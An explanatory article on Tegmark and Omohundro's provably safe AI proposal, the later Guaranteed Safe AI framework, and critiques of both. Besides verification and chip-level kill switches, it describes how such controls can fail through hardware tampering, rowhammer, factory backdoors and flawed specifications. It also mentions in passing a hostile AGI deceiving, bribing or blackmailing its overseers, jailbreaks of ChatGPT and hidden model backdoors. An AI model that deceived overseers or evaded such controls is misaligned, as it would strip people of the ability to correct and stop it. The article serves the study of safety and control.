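# Tegmark and Omohundro's case for provably safe AI as the only path to controllable AGI

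## The 2023 proposal: hardware that runs only software proved safe

Provably safe AI is an approach to AI safety in which a machine may act only after a computer has checked a mathematical proof that the action, or the software behind it, obeys a set of written rules. Max Tegmark and Steve Omohundro published its most ambitious version in September 2023. Tegmark is a physicist at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology and president of the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit that campaigns on the risks of AI. Omohundro is an AI researcher and the founder of Beneficial AI Research. In *Provably Safe Systems*, Tegmark and Omohundro (2023) considered how people could keep control of artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that matches or exceeds people at most intellectual tasks. They concluded that people can be sure of that control only if powerful hardware runs only software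 that carries a checkable proof of safety. They called the paper a manifesto and acknowledged that some of the components it needs did not yet exist.

### Proofs that are hard to find and easy to check

The proposal relies on formal verification, a branch of computer science with roots in Alan Turing's work of the 1940s. It starts from a specification, a precise mathematical statement of what a system must or must not do. For a program that sorts a list of numbers, the specification could be that the output holds the same numbers as the input and that no number is larger than the one after it. Formal verification means proving mathematically that the program, as modelled, meets the specification for every possible list, whereas testing checks only some of them.

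A proof in a formal language is a string of symbols in which each line must be an axiom or follow from earlier lines by a fixed rule. Finding one is difficult because the number of candidate strings grows exponentially with their length. Tegmark and Omohundro give the example of a proof that splits into two halves, each of length n. If searching for a proof of length n takes about 2ⁿ attempts, searching for the whole proof takes 2²ⁿ, while searching for the two halves separately takes only 2ⁿ + 2ⁿ. When n is 20, that is roughly a trillion attempts compared with two million. This is one reason they are optimistic about automated proving, since large programs already consist of small functions that an AI system could verify one at a time.

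Checking a proof takes far less work than finding one. A proof checker is a small program that confirms each step of a proof follows the rules, regardless of who or what wrote it. Tegmark and Omohundro give the example of a 300-line Python checker for Metamath, a formal language for mathematics. The figure appears to come from a user's estimate on the Metamath home page. Tegmark (2023), in *Provably Safe AI*, a talk that December, put it at 350 lines, and Omohundro, in *Regulating AGI* (2025), pointed to a working checker of 708 lines. Any of these is short enough for one person to read in full. People could therefore rely on a proof too long for anyone to follow, even from an AI system they distrust, provided they trust the checker and understand the specification.

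### Proof-carrying code and seL4

Programmers had long used this asymmetry to deal with untrusted software. In *Safe Kernel Extensions Without Run-Time Checking*, Necula and Lee (1996) considered an operating-system kernel, the core program that manages a computer's memory and devices, that has to run code from an untrusted source. They proposed proof-carrying code, which is software delivered with a machine-checkable proof that it meets a specification. They tested it on packet filters, small programs that sort network traffic. After a one-time proof check, which took one to three milliseconds, the filters ran with no further safety checks and were faster than filters made safe by other methods.

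Tegmark and Omohundro build on a procedure that Necula described in *Proof-Carrying Code* (1997). The recipient of the code first publishes a safety policy, such as a rule that a program may read only certain parts of memory. The supplier uses the program and the policy to derive a logical formula that, if true, guarantees that the program complies. The supplier then proves the formula and ships the proof with the code. The recipient derives the formula again from the code it received and checks the proof against it. If somebody has altered the program on the way, the proof normally no longer fits, and any altered program that still passes also satisfies the policy. The recipient therefore doesn't need a signature or any trust in the supplier.

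These early proofs covered modest properties, chiefly the correct use of memory, and Necula and Lee already named generating proofs as the main practical difficulty. The microkernel seL4, a deliberately minimal kernel that researchers verified largely by hand, shows how much work a proof can take. According to *Proof Statistics* by Trustworthy Systems, the group that built it, the kernel had 8,700 lines of C when the team completed the first proof in 2009. The proof covered 7,500 of those lines and was itself 200,000 lines long, and the whole project took about 25 person-years. The team found 160 bugs in the C code, 144 of them during verification and 16 in earlier testing and use.

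The developers of seL4 report no functional correctness defects in the verified code in more than 15 years, although they have found small defects in every class of code that the proofs leave out. seL4's *What the Proofs Assume* lists those exclusions, including the start-up code, some 340 lines of assembly code and the hardware, which must work as modelled and be free of tampering. The developers warn that even with a proof, "there are no absolute guarantees about the physical world." Tegmark and Omohundro want to extend proof to the physical world. They also want AI to do the proving, since safe infrastructure on the scale they have in mind would need thousands of projects like seL4.

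### Why training and testing do not satisfy them

AI companies mostly try to make their models safe through training. In reinforcement learning from human feedback, developers build a model of which answers people prefer and use it to tune the neural network. Tegmark and Omohundro consider this valuable but inadequate against an adversary, such as a hostile AGI or a person using one. The training makes bad behaviour rarer without eliminating it. They quote Wolf and colleagues, who argued in *Fundamental Limitations of Alignment in Large Language Models* (2023) that any process that weakens an undesired behaviour without removing it leaves the model open to prompts that bring it back.

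A malicious user may not need such prompts. When Meta gave academics access to a powerful language model, its weights (the learned numbers that make up the model) leaked within a week. An anonymous programmer altered another open model into "Chaos-GPT" and gave it the goal of destroying humanity. The leading laboratories cannot control copies like these, however careful they are with their own products.

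Developers' tests for dangerous behaviour, called evaluations, can find problems but cannot rule them out. An undiscovered fault in an ordinary product may cause no harm for years, but a capable opponent will look for it. Tegmark and Omohundro therefore call for a "security mindset", which means designing a system on the assumption that someone very able is trying to break it. They support this with an argument from mathematical logic that a system without a safety proof must contain some way to violate safety.

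An AGI's computations endanger people only when they lead to harmful actions, so Tegmark and Omohundro want safeguards both in the AGI and in the chips, laboratories, vehicles and networks through which its computations could affect the world.

### The five parts of the proposal

Tegmark and Omohundro introduced a small vocabulary for these safeguards.

| Term | Meaning | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Provably compliant system | Any system of hardware, software or social rules that provably meets a specification | The general category, which takes in all the rest |
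| Provably compliant hardware | A physical device proved to meet a specification | A lock that opens only for the correct key |
| Proof-carrying code | Software delivered with a machine-checkable proof that it meets a specification | A server program with a proof that nobody can log in without valid credentials |
| Provable contract | Secure hardware that permits an action only after checking that it complies with a formal rule | A gate in the controls of a drone or a DNA synthesiser |
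| Provable meta-contract | Secure hardware that controls how people create or change provable contracts | A voting procedure for amending a contract |

The arrangement depends on hardware that restricts which software can run. Most AI runs on graphics processing units (GPUs), chips that perform many calculations at once. A provably compliant GPU could run only proof-carrying code that meets the GPU's specification. Tegmark and Omohundro compare this restriction to a law of physics, saying that non-compliant code could no more run on such a chip than a perpetual motion machine could work.

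Provable contracts generalise the "smart contracts" of cryptocurrency, which are programs on a shared public ledger that make a payment automatically once certain conditions hold. In Omohundro's later description, an AGI proposes an action and attaches a proof that the action satisfies the contract. The contract hardware checks the proof and executes the action if and only if the proof is valid. Omohundro prefers this to a "human in the loop" because people think too slowly to supervise an AGI, and because an AGI could deceive, bribe or blackmail them. His slogan for this approach is "Humans-Define-the-Loop", meaning that people write the rules that machines enforce.

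Tegmark and Omohundro do not sharply distinguish a contract from a compliant device. They define a provable contract as a piece of secure hardware, and in one passage they define compliant hardware as hardware that such a contract governs. The contract is easiest to picture as a gate inside the device. Meta-contracts determine who may alter the gate. At the highest level, they imagine a meta-contract that encodes basic human values and that all other contracts must satisfy, though they do not attempt to write it.

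### From neural network to ordinary code

Producing proof-carrying code involves four tasks: discovering the algorithm and the knowledge it needs, writing the specification, writing the code, and proving that the code meets the specification. Traditionally, people did all four. Tegmark and Omohundro would leave the specification to people, with AGI helping them catch omissions, and give the other three tasks to AI. They would also require people, not AI systems, to write the proof checker.

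This division makes safety depend heavily on the specification. If the AI makes a mistake in the code or the proof, the check fails and the program does not run, but a program that does the wrong thing can pass the check if people wrote the specification incorrectly. Tegmark and Omohundro would begin with rules that are easy to state, such as "nobody can access a computer without valid credentials," and leave harder ones, such as "don't drive humanity extinct," for later.

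Tegmark and Omohundro call their next step "controversial". The powerful systems that people finally deploy would generally be ordinary code rather than neural networks, because the inner workings of a language model look far too messy for formal verification. Neural networks would make the discoveries that this code puts to use. Networks learn well because they are differentiable, which means that at each step of training, calculus shows how a small change in every parameter would affect the error. A search through all possible Python programs has no such guidance. Once training is over, however, the network is only one of many ways to organise a large parallel computation, and they expect verified software to match its performance. Their evidence for this is slight, mainly that older methods beat neural networks at some basic tasks, such as interpolating between data points in a few dimensions.

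Tegmark and Omohundro see two ways to turn what a neural network has learned into code. First, a language model could write the program directly, just as a physicist can write down the law of gravity without being able to inspect her own neurons. They concede that a system may have to reach the level of AGI before it can turn all its knowledge into code, and some researchers think that would be too late. The second way is mechanistic interpretability, the study of how a trained neural network computes its outputs. A separate AI system with access to all the network's artificial neurons and weights would work out what the network has learned and rewrite it as a program.

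Tegmark demonstrated the interpretability route on a toy case in his December 2023 talk. He and Ziming Liu trained a recurrent neural network, which processes a sequence one item at a time, to add binary numbers. An automated tool then studied the network and produced Python code for the algorithm it had learned. The researchers translated the code into Dafny, a programming language with a built-in verifier, and proved that the algorithm adds any numbers correctly, including those absent from the training data. Addition has an exact specification and a well-known method, so the result shows little about language models. Tegmark hopes that most of a language model's parameters store facts, in which case developers could move the facts into a database and prove theorems about the much smaller part that computes.

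He has kept to the idea since. Tegmark (2025), in *Provably Safe AI*, called it "vericoding", which means having AI write both a program and a proof that the program meets a human's specification. He argued that when a scientist invents a new algorithm for steering a rocket, engineers ask for the algorithm as code and verify it rather than have the scientist steer. He also conjectured that more intelligent networks can export a larger share of their knowledge in this way. Tegmark (2026), in *Neural network interpretability*, still described networks' export of their own learned algorithms into verified code as a research goal, calling it "the ultimate interpretability challenge".

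The 2023 paper also describes a looser arrangement, in which people keep using an inscrutable AI system but require it to supply a safety proof for each action it recommends. Omohundro's later account of contracts as gatekeepers takes the same approach. Under this arrangement, developers don't have to extract code from networks, but somebody must formalise the rules for every kind of action the AI might take. The paper ends with the stricter version, in which every deployed AGI consists of proof-carrying code.

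### One program on one controlled chip

The paper presents expiry dates, location limits and supplies of tokens as separate applications for other researchers to develop. Combined on a single GPU, they would work roughly as follows. Suppose a company wants to run a drug-screening program in a data centre.

1. The company submits the program together with its proof. An industry standard has already fixed the specification, which is stricter for riskier programs.
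2. A proof checker on protected hardware compares the proof with the program. If any step fails, the program goes no further. If the proof is valid, the operating system records the result, so that later runs of the same program need no second check.
3. The contract checks a digital signature, a cryptographic mark that only the holder of a secret key can produce, to confirm that the program comes from an approved project.
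4. The contract compares the chip's position, from a built-in satellite receiver, with the permitted area, and its clock with the program's expiry date.
5. The contract confirms that the chip holds a current supply of tokens. The program then starts, and it uses up tokens for as long as it runs.

If any of these conditions fails, the chip does not run the program.

The tokens provide the kill switch, an idea Tegmark and Omohundro credit to Anthony Aguirre, a physicist and co-founder of the Future of Life Institute. In *Crypto-fed Computation*, Aguirre (2022) proposed chips that fall idle without a steady stream of cryptographic keys. In one of his schemes, the chip pays for each block of computation from a digital wallet and stops when the wallet is empty. In another, it sends a signed request to a controller, which grants or withholds permission for a given number of further operations.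 Whoever supplies the keys can see how much computation is happening, limit it, and end it by withholding them. The ability to end it this way matters most in an emergency, since a regulator could stop a runaway system without having to reach or outwit it.

Aguirre noticed that a chip might request more keys than it needs and save the extras. The short-lived tokens that Tegmark and Omohundro suggest would largely solve this problem, because saved tokens would expire. They compare the scheme to breeding dangerous bacteria to depend on a rare chemical, so that any that escape the laboratory quickly die. A regulatory agency could issue tokens to an approved project, which would pass them on to its own machines.

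The proof is the only one of these checks that concerns what the program does. The others control who runs it, where and for how long, and they don't require proving anything about AI. They would also give some protection if the specification had a gap, as long as someone noticed the problem in time to cut off the supply.

The proposal depends on the security of the chip, which an attacker may have in their possession. Tegmark and Omohundro point to existing defences, such as the protected areas for secret keys in Apple and Intel processors, and devices that erase their keys when sensors detect tampering. For a guarantee, they would want a proof that the sensors detect every physically possible attack. They accept that a determined adversary can destroy any device, and could deliberately trigger a self-erasing chip to put it out of service. Chips can also be compromised at the factory. Researchers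 have shown that a hidden capacitor, charged slowly by a rare instruction, can open a back door in a chip that looks normal. Aguirre raised the more basic problem that people who dislike the locks can buy chips without them unless the law forbids it. Tegmark and Omohundro therefore call for a global industry standard. In *Provably Safe AI* (2024), Goldhaber and Omohundro later sketched a future in which all GPUs execute only constrained models.

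### Blocking a bioterrorist plot

Tegmark and Omohundro show how the parts work together using a scenario from *An Overview of Catastrophic AI Risks* (2023) by Dan Hendrycks, Mantas Mazeika and Thomas Woodside. In it, a terrorist group uses an AGI to design the DNA and protein shell of a deadly virus and the steps for making it. The group hires a chemistry laboratory to synthesise the DNA and assemble the virus. AGI-controlled drones spread it over a crowded area, and AI accounts on social media publicise the group's message afterwards.

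Under Tegmark and Omohundro's proposal, the group would meet an obstacle at each stage. The AI for biochemical design would not release a design without proof that it is safe for humans. If the group tried to run a different AI without that restriction, the data centre's GPUs would not execute it, and chip factories would not sell GPUs that lack the safety checks. If the group obtained a design elsewhere, the laboratory's synthesis machine would not operate without its own safety proof, regardless of what the staff believed about their customer. The drones would not take off without one either. The automated accounts could not flood social media, which would require proof that a human was behind each one.

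Some of these obstacles are much harder to implement than others. A rule about where a drone may fly needs little more than a map and a reliable position. Proving that someone is human is closer to an identity check than to a theorem about safety. But the design program and the synthesis machine need a formal definition of a molecule that is safe for humans, and whether anyone can write one is among the most disputed points in the proposal. The plan can still work if some barriers fail, because attackers have to get past all of them, and the controls on chips apply before anyone has designed a virus.

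Tegmark and Omohundro suggest building this in stages. They would first secure nuclear weapons and biohazard laboratories against attack by an adversarial AGI, and then secure the GPUs that run AGI, the factories that make them and those factories' supply chains. They add that controlling the chip sector could also limit how fast the most advanced AI develops.

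## The argument that only proof can guarantee control, and its revision in 2024

The title of the 2023 paper calls provably safe systems the only path to controllable AGI. The abstract claims more narrowly that proof is the only path that guarantees safe and controlled AGI. Section 8, which contains the main argument, opens by calling the approach "likely" the only way to avoid existential risk and ends by suggesting that it may be the only guaranteed solution.

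The difference matters because a system can be safe without anyone being able to guarantee it. Tegmark and Omohundro distinguish a world in which AGI turns out to be safe from one in which people have extremely high confidence that it is. If a guarantee means mathematical certainty, the abstract's claim is close to true by definition, since such certainty comes only from proof. The title's claim also requires an argument that people will lose control of systems without proofs, which Tegmark and Omohundro try to provide in section 8.

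### The argument from Gödel's theorem

Tegmark and Omohundro reason as follows:

1. By Gödel's completeness theorem, any statement that is true in all models of a set of axioms has a proof from those axioms. Computers have a finite number of states, so if a safety property of a computer has no proof, there must be a way to violate it.
2. A sufficiently powerful AGI may well find that way.
3. If the AGI is malicious, or a malicious person controls it, it will exploit the flaw.
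4. People therefore need technology for which a safety proof exists.
5. They also need to write the proof down and check it. Otherwise they must rely on beliefs and evidence, which an adversary can manipulate.

In logic, a "model" is any mathematical structure in which the axioms hold. If a rule has no proof, the theorem implies that it fails in at least one such structure, but that structure may not be the one people care about. For example, the usual axioms of arithmetic hold for the ordinary whole numbers and for stranger systems with extra "numbers". Some statements are true of the ordinary numbers but false in the stranger systems, so the axioms can't prove them. Similarly, a program with unlimited memory could be safe in every run and still have no safety proof.

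The appeal to finite states avoids this problem. If the axioms completely describe a finite machine, every structure that satisfies them is a copy of that machine, so a rule that cannot be proved from them must fail in the machine itself.

For example, suppose the airlock of a biology laboratory has two doors that must never be open together. The controller stores one bit for each door, so it has four states. It starts with both doors closed and opens a door only when the other is closed. A search that tries every command from every state the controller can reach finds three states, but never the one with both doors open. The record of that search proves that the controller never opens both doors at once. If the programmer had forgotten to make the controller check the outer door before opening the inner one, the same search would have found a sequence of commands that opens both.

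The argument's starting point is therefore sound for a finite machine that someone has fully described. But each additional bit of memory doubles the number of states, so a machine with only 300 bits has 2³⁰⁰ states, or about 2 × 10⁹⁰, which is more than any computer could list.

Much shorter proofs often exist because programs have structure. *beliefs about formal methods and ai safety* (2025), an essay by the writer of a newsletter on the subject, gives the example of induction. If a fact holds for zero, and holds for the next whole number whenever it holds for one, then it holds for all of them. A proof of a few lines can therefore cover infinitely many cases, and this kind of reasoning works for much ordinary code. Other programs are much harder to prove things about. If a program crashes only when it finds a counterexample to a famous conjecture about prime numbers, proving that it never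 crashes would require settling the conjecture.

Gödel's theorem sets no limit on the length of a proof and gives no practical way to find one. If a search for a safety proof fails, the system may be flawed, or it may be safe and the proof still undiscovered. A rule that admits only proved systems would exclude it in either case. Tegmark and Omohundro accept that safety could be very expensive. They put the world's annual output at $105 trillion and ask whether survival is worth $1 trillion or $50 trillion. High enough stakes are a reason to insist on proof, but they do not make every unproved system dangerous.

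### Whether an attacker would find the flaw

An attacker also has to search a very large number of possible states. A machine with 300 bits has about 2 × 10⁹⁰ of them, and if only one is unsafe, finding it may be as hard as finding a proof would have been.

Cryptography depends on this difficulty. An intruder could guess the secret 300-bit key that opens a lock, so the rule "no intruder ever gets in" is strictly false and has no proof. But each guess has about one chance in 2 × 10⁹⁰ of being right, so even a superintelligent guesser would fail. The lock is secure as long as nobody finds a better method than guessing.

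Ordinary software is usually far weaker than that. Verification exposed many bugs even in seL4's small kernel, and Tegmark and Omohundro point to serious flaws in ssh and bash, two of the most widely used programs on servers. Omohundro's later versions of the argument rely more on such experience. In an August 2024 comment, he still cited Gödel and called the approach "not optional", but added that complex systems are "very unlikely to be accidentally safe". Early the next year, in a comment on the researcher Nora Ammann's post *In response to critiques of Guaranteed Safe AI* (2025), he wrote that a complex system without a formal safety proof is "very likely to be unsafe".

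"Very likely" is easier to defend than the "must" of 2023, but it is a claim about how people build software, and the completeness theorem does not support it. The evidence for it is good where complex software faces a capable attacker, but weaker for small or isolated systems.

The step from finding a flaw to exploiting it needs less argument. A malicious AGI will use a flaw that serves its purpose if it can reach the system, and with powerful models freely available, somebody will probably try to exploit one.

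### The model and the machine

The theorem applies only to the machine that the axioms describe, so an attacker can exploit physical behaviour that the axioms leave out. Omohundro noted in 2024 that in most memory chips, a program can flip bits in one row by repeatedly accessing neighbouring rows. This fault, called rowhammer, can defeat security assumptions about the processor. His general answer is to extend the formal model down to the physics of the device, which he and Tegmark had already listed as an open problem. They wrote that any physical system can be approximated as a computation, and that the challenge is to bound the error and work out what it implies for the device's behaviour.

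*Accountable partial understanding*, a 2026 paper on the security of AI agents, treats such limits as normal. It states that a proof depends on its assumptions and on the formal description matching the deployed system, and that formal evidence is meaningful only within those boundaries.

Even with a checked proof, people need ordinary evidence that the chip matches its description and that its sensors work, and an adversary can tamper with that evidence. This weakens the contrast between proof and evidence in the argument's last step.

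### Who can write the rules?

A proof is also only as useful as the rule it establishes. In October 2023, a commenter on the paper objected that nobody could formalise even its simpler examples. A specification that an AI must refuse to help terrorists spread harmful viruses, for example, would have to define "virus", "terrorist" and "help" in terms of the program's inputs and outputs, with definitions that work even in unusual cases.

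The commenter thought that even "dog" was too hard to specify. The specification would be a function that takes the roughly 3.1 million numbers in a 1,024 by 1,024 pixel colour image and returns the true probability that the image shows a dog. The best available method is to train a neural network on pictures of dogs and adopt whatever function it computes. A proof that another system matches that function would then depend on trusting the first network.

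Omohundro replied that coarse rules are enough to prevent existential catastrophes. He suggested rules against software faults such as buffer overflows, in which a program writes past the end of the memory reserved for it, and rules that cars, planes and robots should not crash into things or harm people. A specification can define a buffer overflow exactly, because the definition refers only to the program's own memory, but "harm people" is as hard to define as "virus". A program could also obey every rule about memory and still design a pathogen. Coarse rules prevent a catastrophe only if every way of causing it requires a machine that such rules can control.

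The 2023 paper proposed that AI should withhold any biochemical design not proven safe for humans. In his 2025 comment on Ammann's post, Omohundro described a simpler arrangement for DNA synthesis, in which a biosafety board lists the permitted sequences and the synthesis machine refuses all others. This rule is easy to formalise because the machine only has to check each sequence against the list. But the board still has to judge what is safe, and researchers cannot make anything new until it approves. Zac Hatfield-Dodds, a sceptic of the programme, had illustrated the difficulty by asking readers to specify safety for a biology laboratory in a way that blocks unsafe outcomes but not the work of Kevin Esvelt, a biologist who studies how to prevent the misuse of synthetic DNA.

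An early reviewer of the 2023 paper found its strategy plausible but thought the argument for "only" was too strong, for a related reason. The rules people write will probably not match what they need. A system can break overly strict rules without endangering anyone, so the lack of a proof is weak evidence of danger, and a system that provably follows overly weak rules can still cause a disaster. The list of permitted sequences errs on the strict side, while rules about memory would be far too weak on their own.

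The dispute has continued as AI has taken over more of the work. *beliefs about formal methods and ai safety* says that a proof closes the gap between code and specification but not the gap between specification and world. AI systems can draft specifications, but this does not reliably close the second gap. *Toward Safe LLM Agents* (2026), a survey of 38 studies on verifying AI agents' plans, found that rules translated automatically from ordinary language are usually well formed but often have the wrong meaning. A proof based on a rule with the wrong meaning gives false assurance. *The Missing Layer* (2026) likewise concludes that turning human intentions into machine-checkable specifications is not yet a mature branch of engineering.

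### Guaranteed safe AI

By May 2024, Tegmark and Omohundro had joined a larger group with a more flexible plan. *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI* (Dalrymple, Skalse et al., 2024) defined a family of approaches that aim to give AI systems high-assurance, quantitative safety guarantees. Its 17 authors also include the computer scientists Yoshua Bengio and Stuart Russell. Four of the 17, including Tegmark, had realised at the 2023 AI safety summit at Bletchley Park how similar their research plans were.

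A guaranteed safe system has three components. The world model is a mathematical description of how the AI's outputs affect its surroundings. The safety specification defines which effects are acceptable. The verifier guarantees that the AI satisfies the specification, relative to the world model. For a self-driving car, the world model would cover the road, the weather and the possible behaviour of other drivers. The specification might limit the probability of a collision, and the verifier would establish that the car stays within the limit.

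The definition also requires the specification to reflect society's criteria for acceptable risk. The world model must include every future effect relevant to the specification. Where feasible, it should also be a sound over-approximation, meaning that it includes every outcome that can happen and possibly some that can't. Ammann, a co-author of the paper, gives the example of a model that predicts only that a temperature will stay below 50 degrees. This prediction is imprecise, but it can support a guarantee if it is true.

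Dalrymple and colleagues grade each component by how much safety it would provide if it worked:

| Level | World model | Safety specification | Verifier |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | None; assumptions remain implicit in the AI's training | None | No quantitative guarantee |
| 1 | A trained black-box simulator | The intuitions of human judges | Improvised tests |
| 2 | A learned generator of causal models, which people test against models of their own | Rules in ordinary language that a black-box AI interprets | A standard set of tests |
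| 3 | Causal models that human experts have fully audited | Handwritten rules for limited properties that are fairly easy to formalise | Tests with randomised content |
| 4 | Models with a proof that they soundly simplify the laws of physics | Logical rules that use neural networks to recognise some human concepts | Automated search for inputs that cause failures |
| 5 | None needed, because the specification covers all possible worlds | Rules whose parts AI wrote and people audited | The same search, using the AI's internal states as well |
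| 6 | | Handwritten rules for comprehensive safety | A method that would cover every input if it ran forever |
| 7 | | Everything that humans might want, in all contexts | The same eventual coverage, starting where failures seem most likely |
| 8 | | | The same, with a known limit on what remains unchecked after a finite time |
| 9 | | | A sound upper limit on the probability of failure, which may be zero |
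| 10 | | | The same, with a proof short enough for people to read and check |

They divide the approaches on each scale into those that qualify as guaranteed safe, borderline cases, and those that fail. Strong guarantees require a verifier at level 8, 9 or 10. The boundary is slightly unclear because the formal definition also accepts the asymptotic guarantees that levels 6 and 7 provide. Under an asymptotic guarantee, the risk estimate would become correct given unlimited computation, but it may be wrong when the computation stops.

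The levels can vary within one system. Engineers might have a rigorous model of a car's sensors and a much weaker one of its passengers. A high level on one scale does not make up for a low level on another. For example, a formal proof that relies on a black-box simulator guarantees only what happens in the simulator. The 2023 proposal belongs near the strict end because it calls for proofs that violations are impossible and models that reach down to physics. It does not need level 10, since a small proof checker can confirm a proof that nobody could read.

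Dalrymple and colleagues still consider testing inadequate on its own. OpenAI evaluated ChatGPT for months, but users got around its safeguards within a day of its release. A developer could also give a model a backdoor that testers cannot practically detect without knowing the trigger. This is a strong reason not to rely on tests, though an attacker who doesn't know the trigger would also struggle to find the backdoor.

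### From certainty to a portfolio

The 2024 framework expanded what counts as a guarantee to include limits on the probability of a violation, as well as proofs that a violation is impossible. This is closer to how engineers in other fields treat safety. According to figures that Dalrymple and colleagues cite, about a quarter of the bridges built in the 1870s collapsed within a decade, and better theory later reduced the failure rate to below 0.4% per decade.

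Probabilities can also account for errors in the world model. Suppose a proof covers n steps, and the model is wrong with a probability of at most ε at each step. The system should then obey its specification in the real world with a probability of at least (1 − ε)ⁿ. If ε is one in 10,000, the guarantee is about 90% over 1,000 steps but only 37% over 10,000. This is one reason to verify an AI for a limited period and then require it to pass verification again.

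The value of ε must come from evidence about the world, and an adversary may change it. Omohundro warned in 2024 that an attacker can sometimes influence variables that look random. An error rate measured under normal conditions offers little protection against someone searching for the model's mistakes, so probabilistic guarantees also need a model of the attacker.

The framework also allows the AI itself to remain a black box, whereas the 2023 paper had ended by insisting on proof-carrying code. Dalrymple and colleagues accept an AI produced by any method, interpretable or not, as long as the verifier can establish that its outputs are safe. Omohundro likewise relied on gatekeepers in his 2025 comment. Checking outputs removes the need to turn the whole network into ordinary code, but the network then has to run before anyone has proved it safe, so the barrier around it must hold.

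Dalrymple and colleagues revise "only" most directly late in the paper, where they write that guaranteed safe AI "may not be the only route" to quantitative guarantees. As an alternative, they describe extracting an interpretable policy (the rules by which an AI chooses its actions) from a neural network and proving directly that the policy is safe. This avoids a separate world model, but the policy may be harder to describe than the world. For example, the rules of chess are much simpler than a policy for playing chess well.

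That alternative closely resembles the 2023 paper's route from neural network to verified code, and the same authors cite that paper as a central example of guaranteed safe AI. The parts of the 2023 proposal need to be classified separately, however. Its controls on physical devices fit the definition because they rely on a model of the device and its surroundings. A proof about extracted code fits only if it also covers what the code's outputs do in the world.

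The concession is also narrow, because both routes end in a formal guarantee. Hatfield-Dodds had turned down an offer to co-author the paper because he considered it too enthusiastic about formal verification and too dismissive of other methods. When he explained this in August 2024, a co-author replied by quoting the passage about other routes. That passage does not address his view that developers should combine formal methods with experiments and use whatever works.

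The paper's recommendation of a portfolio comes closer to doing so. Since nobody knows when dangerous capabilities will arrive, Dalrymple and colleagues want investment in both cheap evaluations and ambitious proofs, so that the best available protection is ready at any time. They also recommend defence in depth, or several layers of protection in case one fails. They still argue that their approach may be necessary for high assurance, but under this plan people would use other safeguards before a complete proof was available.

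Supporters have since disagreed about how far to take this. Ammann wrote in 2025 that guaranteed safe AI does not promise "100% safety" and does not solve every risk from AI. *beliefs about formal methods and ai safety* presents proof as one imperfect layer among several and reports that Omohundro would rather close the gap between the specification and the world than fully embrace defence in depth. *AI Security Priorities* (2026), a research agenda for the whole field, ranks formal verification of security properties ninth in importance because it can secure many vulnerable components but cannot eliminate all risks.

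## Whether it can be built: objections, replies and results up to 2026

In August 2024, Andrew Dickson argued that nobody will soon produce formal proofs of safety against the most serious threats from AI. This objection applies even if proof is only one layer of protection among several. *In response to critiques of Guaranteed Safe AI* lists his essay as one of the two most substantive critiques of the programme, alongside Zac Hatfield-Dodds's talk *Formal Verification is Overrated*. Between them, Dickson and Hatfield-Dodds doubt that people can model the world well enough, that AI will help in time, and that verified programs can replace neural networks.

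### Modelling the physical world

Dickson started from the premise that a proof is about symbols. Before the Perseverance rover landed on Mars in 2021, engineers at the Jet Propulsion Laboratory verified part of its landing computer with a tool that explores every state a design can reach. This let them rule out design errors for all valid inputs. It did not prove that the rover would land safely, or even rule out a defective transistor stopping the computer. Dickson cited an analysis that attributes about 20% of the risk of failure on Mars missions to software. On that estimate, perfect software verification would leave about 80% of the risk in place.

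Biology is even harder to predict. Dickson thought predicting precisely how a new virus would affect people requires simulating the virus and a human body over several years. A leading simulation in 2022 covered 20 minutes in the life of one minimal cell, and a human body has about 36 trillion cells. The simulation would also need data on the body's starting state. In 2024, Google researchers finished mapping a cubic millimetre of human brain, about a millionth of the whole brain, and the map took up 1.4 petabytes.

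Hatfield-Dodds, who maintains a widely used tool for testing Python programs, made a similar complaint about Tegmark and Omohundro's DNA synthesiser. Building a machine that proves its products safe for humans would take something like a thousand years of progress in microbiology, he said, because biologists don't know what much of our own genetic material does. He also objected that a world model only moves the problem, because somebody still has to show that the model matches reality. He would rather researchers spent the time working out directly which threats to worry about and why.

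Ammann replied that these critics ask for more precision than safety requires. A sound over-approximation can leave most details unspecified, so it doesn't need a complete record of the starting conditions. For example, guaranteeing that a virus cannot infect people doesn't require predicting how often a patient will cough. Ammann proposed checking every protein the virus encodes against every protein on the surface of human cells, and modelling whether any pair would let the virus enter a cell. Each calculation would cover a patch of membrane about 100 nanometres in radius. The test would also reject some useful gene therapies, because they have to enter cells to work.

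This is a far smaller task than simulating a body, though Ammann accepts that the wider defence system built around it is beyond current capabilities. The approach is also sound only if the model includes every way of causing harm. Ruling out cell entry is a well-defined goal, but it is narrower than "safe for humans". Dickson had pointed out that somebody could use gene-editing tools to insert a dangerous sequence into human cells, even if it could not enter them by itself.

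Engineers can watch for possible errors in a model with a runtime monitor, which compares sensor readings with the model's predictions and hands control to a more cautious program if the two diverge. Ammann gives the example of a table-tennis robot that Google DeepMind trained in simulation. The soft rubber of the bat was the hardest part to model, and the engineers approximated it with three extra springs. Nobody had proved a limit on the resulting error, but a monitor could detect when the real ball stopped behaving like the simulated one.

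Engineers can also verify a system for a short period at a time. In a black-box simplex architecture, for example, an advanced controller runs the system while a simpler one serves as a backup. The verifier only has to show that, for at least the next two steps, the system will stay in a state from which the backup can recover. This suits a drone that can land or a power grid that can shed load, but it offers little protection against irreversible actions, such as publishing the design of a pathogen.

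The bound (1 − ε)ⁿ from the 2024 framework, where ε is the model's error per step and n is the number of steps, shows how accurate the model has to be. Over 1,000 steps, an error of 0.001 per step leaves an assurance of only about 37%, while an error of 0.000001 leaves 99.9%. When ε is small, the assurance depends almost entirely on the product of n and ε, so a system that runs ten times longer needs a model with a tenth of the error for the same assurance. At one step per second, 1,000 steps take less than 17 minutes, and keeping the assurance at 99.9% for a year would require an error of about three in 100 billion per step.

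Repeating the verification every 17 minutes would not by itself reduce the risk over the year, because the small risks from each period would add up. Short periods help when somebody corrects the model between verifications, or when a monitor stops the system before an error causes harm.

Dalrymple and colleagues offer a more general reply to the claim that the world is too complex to model. Many of the worst scenarios involve an AI that carries out complicated plans reliably, which it can do only if sufficiently accurate models of the world are possible. The reply has some force, but an attacker needs to predict the results of only one plan, perhaps with a network that nobody can interpret, whereas a guarantee has to cover every plan the attacker might try. Dalrymple and colleagues doubt that anyone can model human behaviour both accurately and interpretably, so they suggest listing a set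 of things each person might do and requiring the AI's actions to be safe in every case. Fewer useful actions will meet that requirement as the set gets wider.

Omohundro replied to Dickson that engineers can design systems to be verifiable. No procedure can decide for every possible program whether it is safe, but engineers can choose to deploy only programs they can verify. He made the same argument about physical devices, adding that physicists have a complete account of the laws that govern everyday matter and that engineers have formal models of fluids, materials and circuits. This is a good answer for things that people build, such as a synthesis machine, which engineers can redesign to make it easier to verify. But they can't redesign the human cells that the machine's products might infect.

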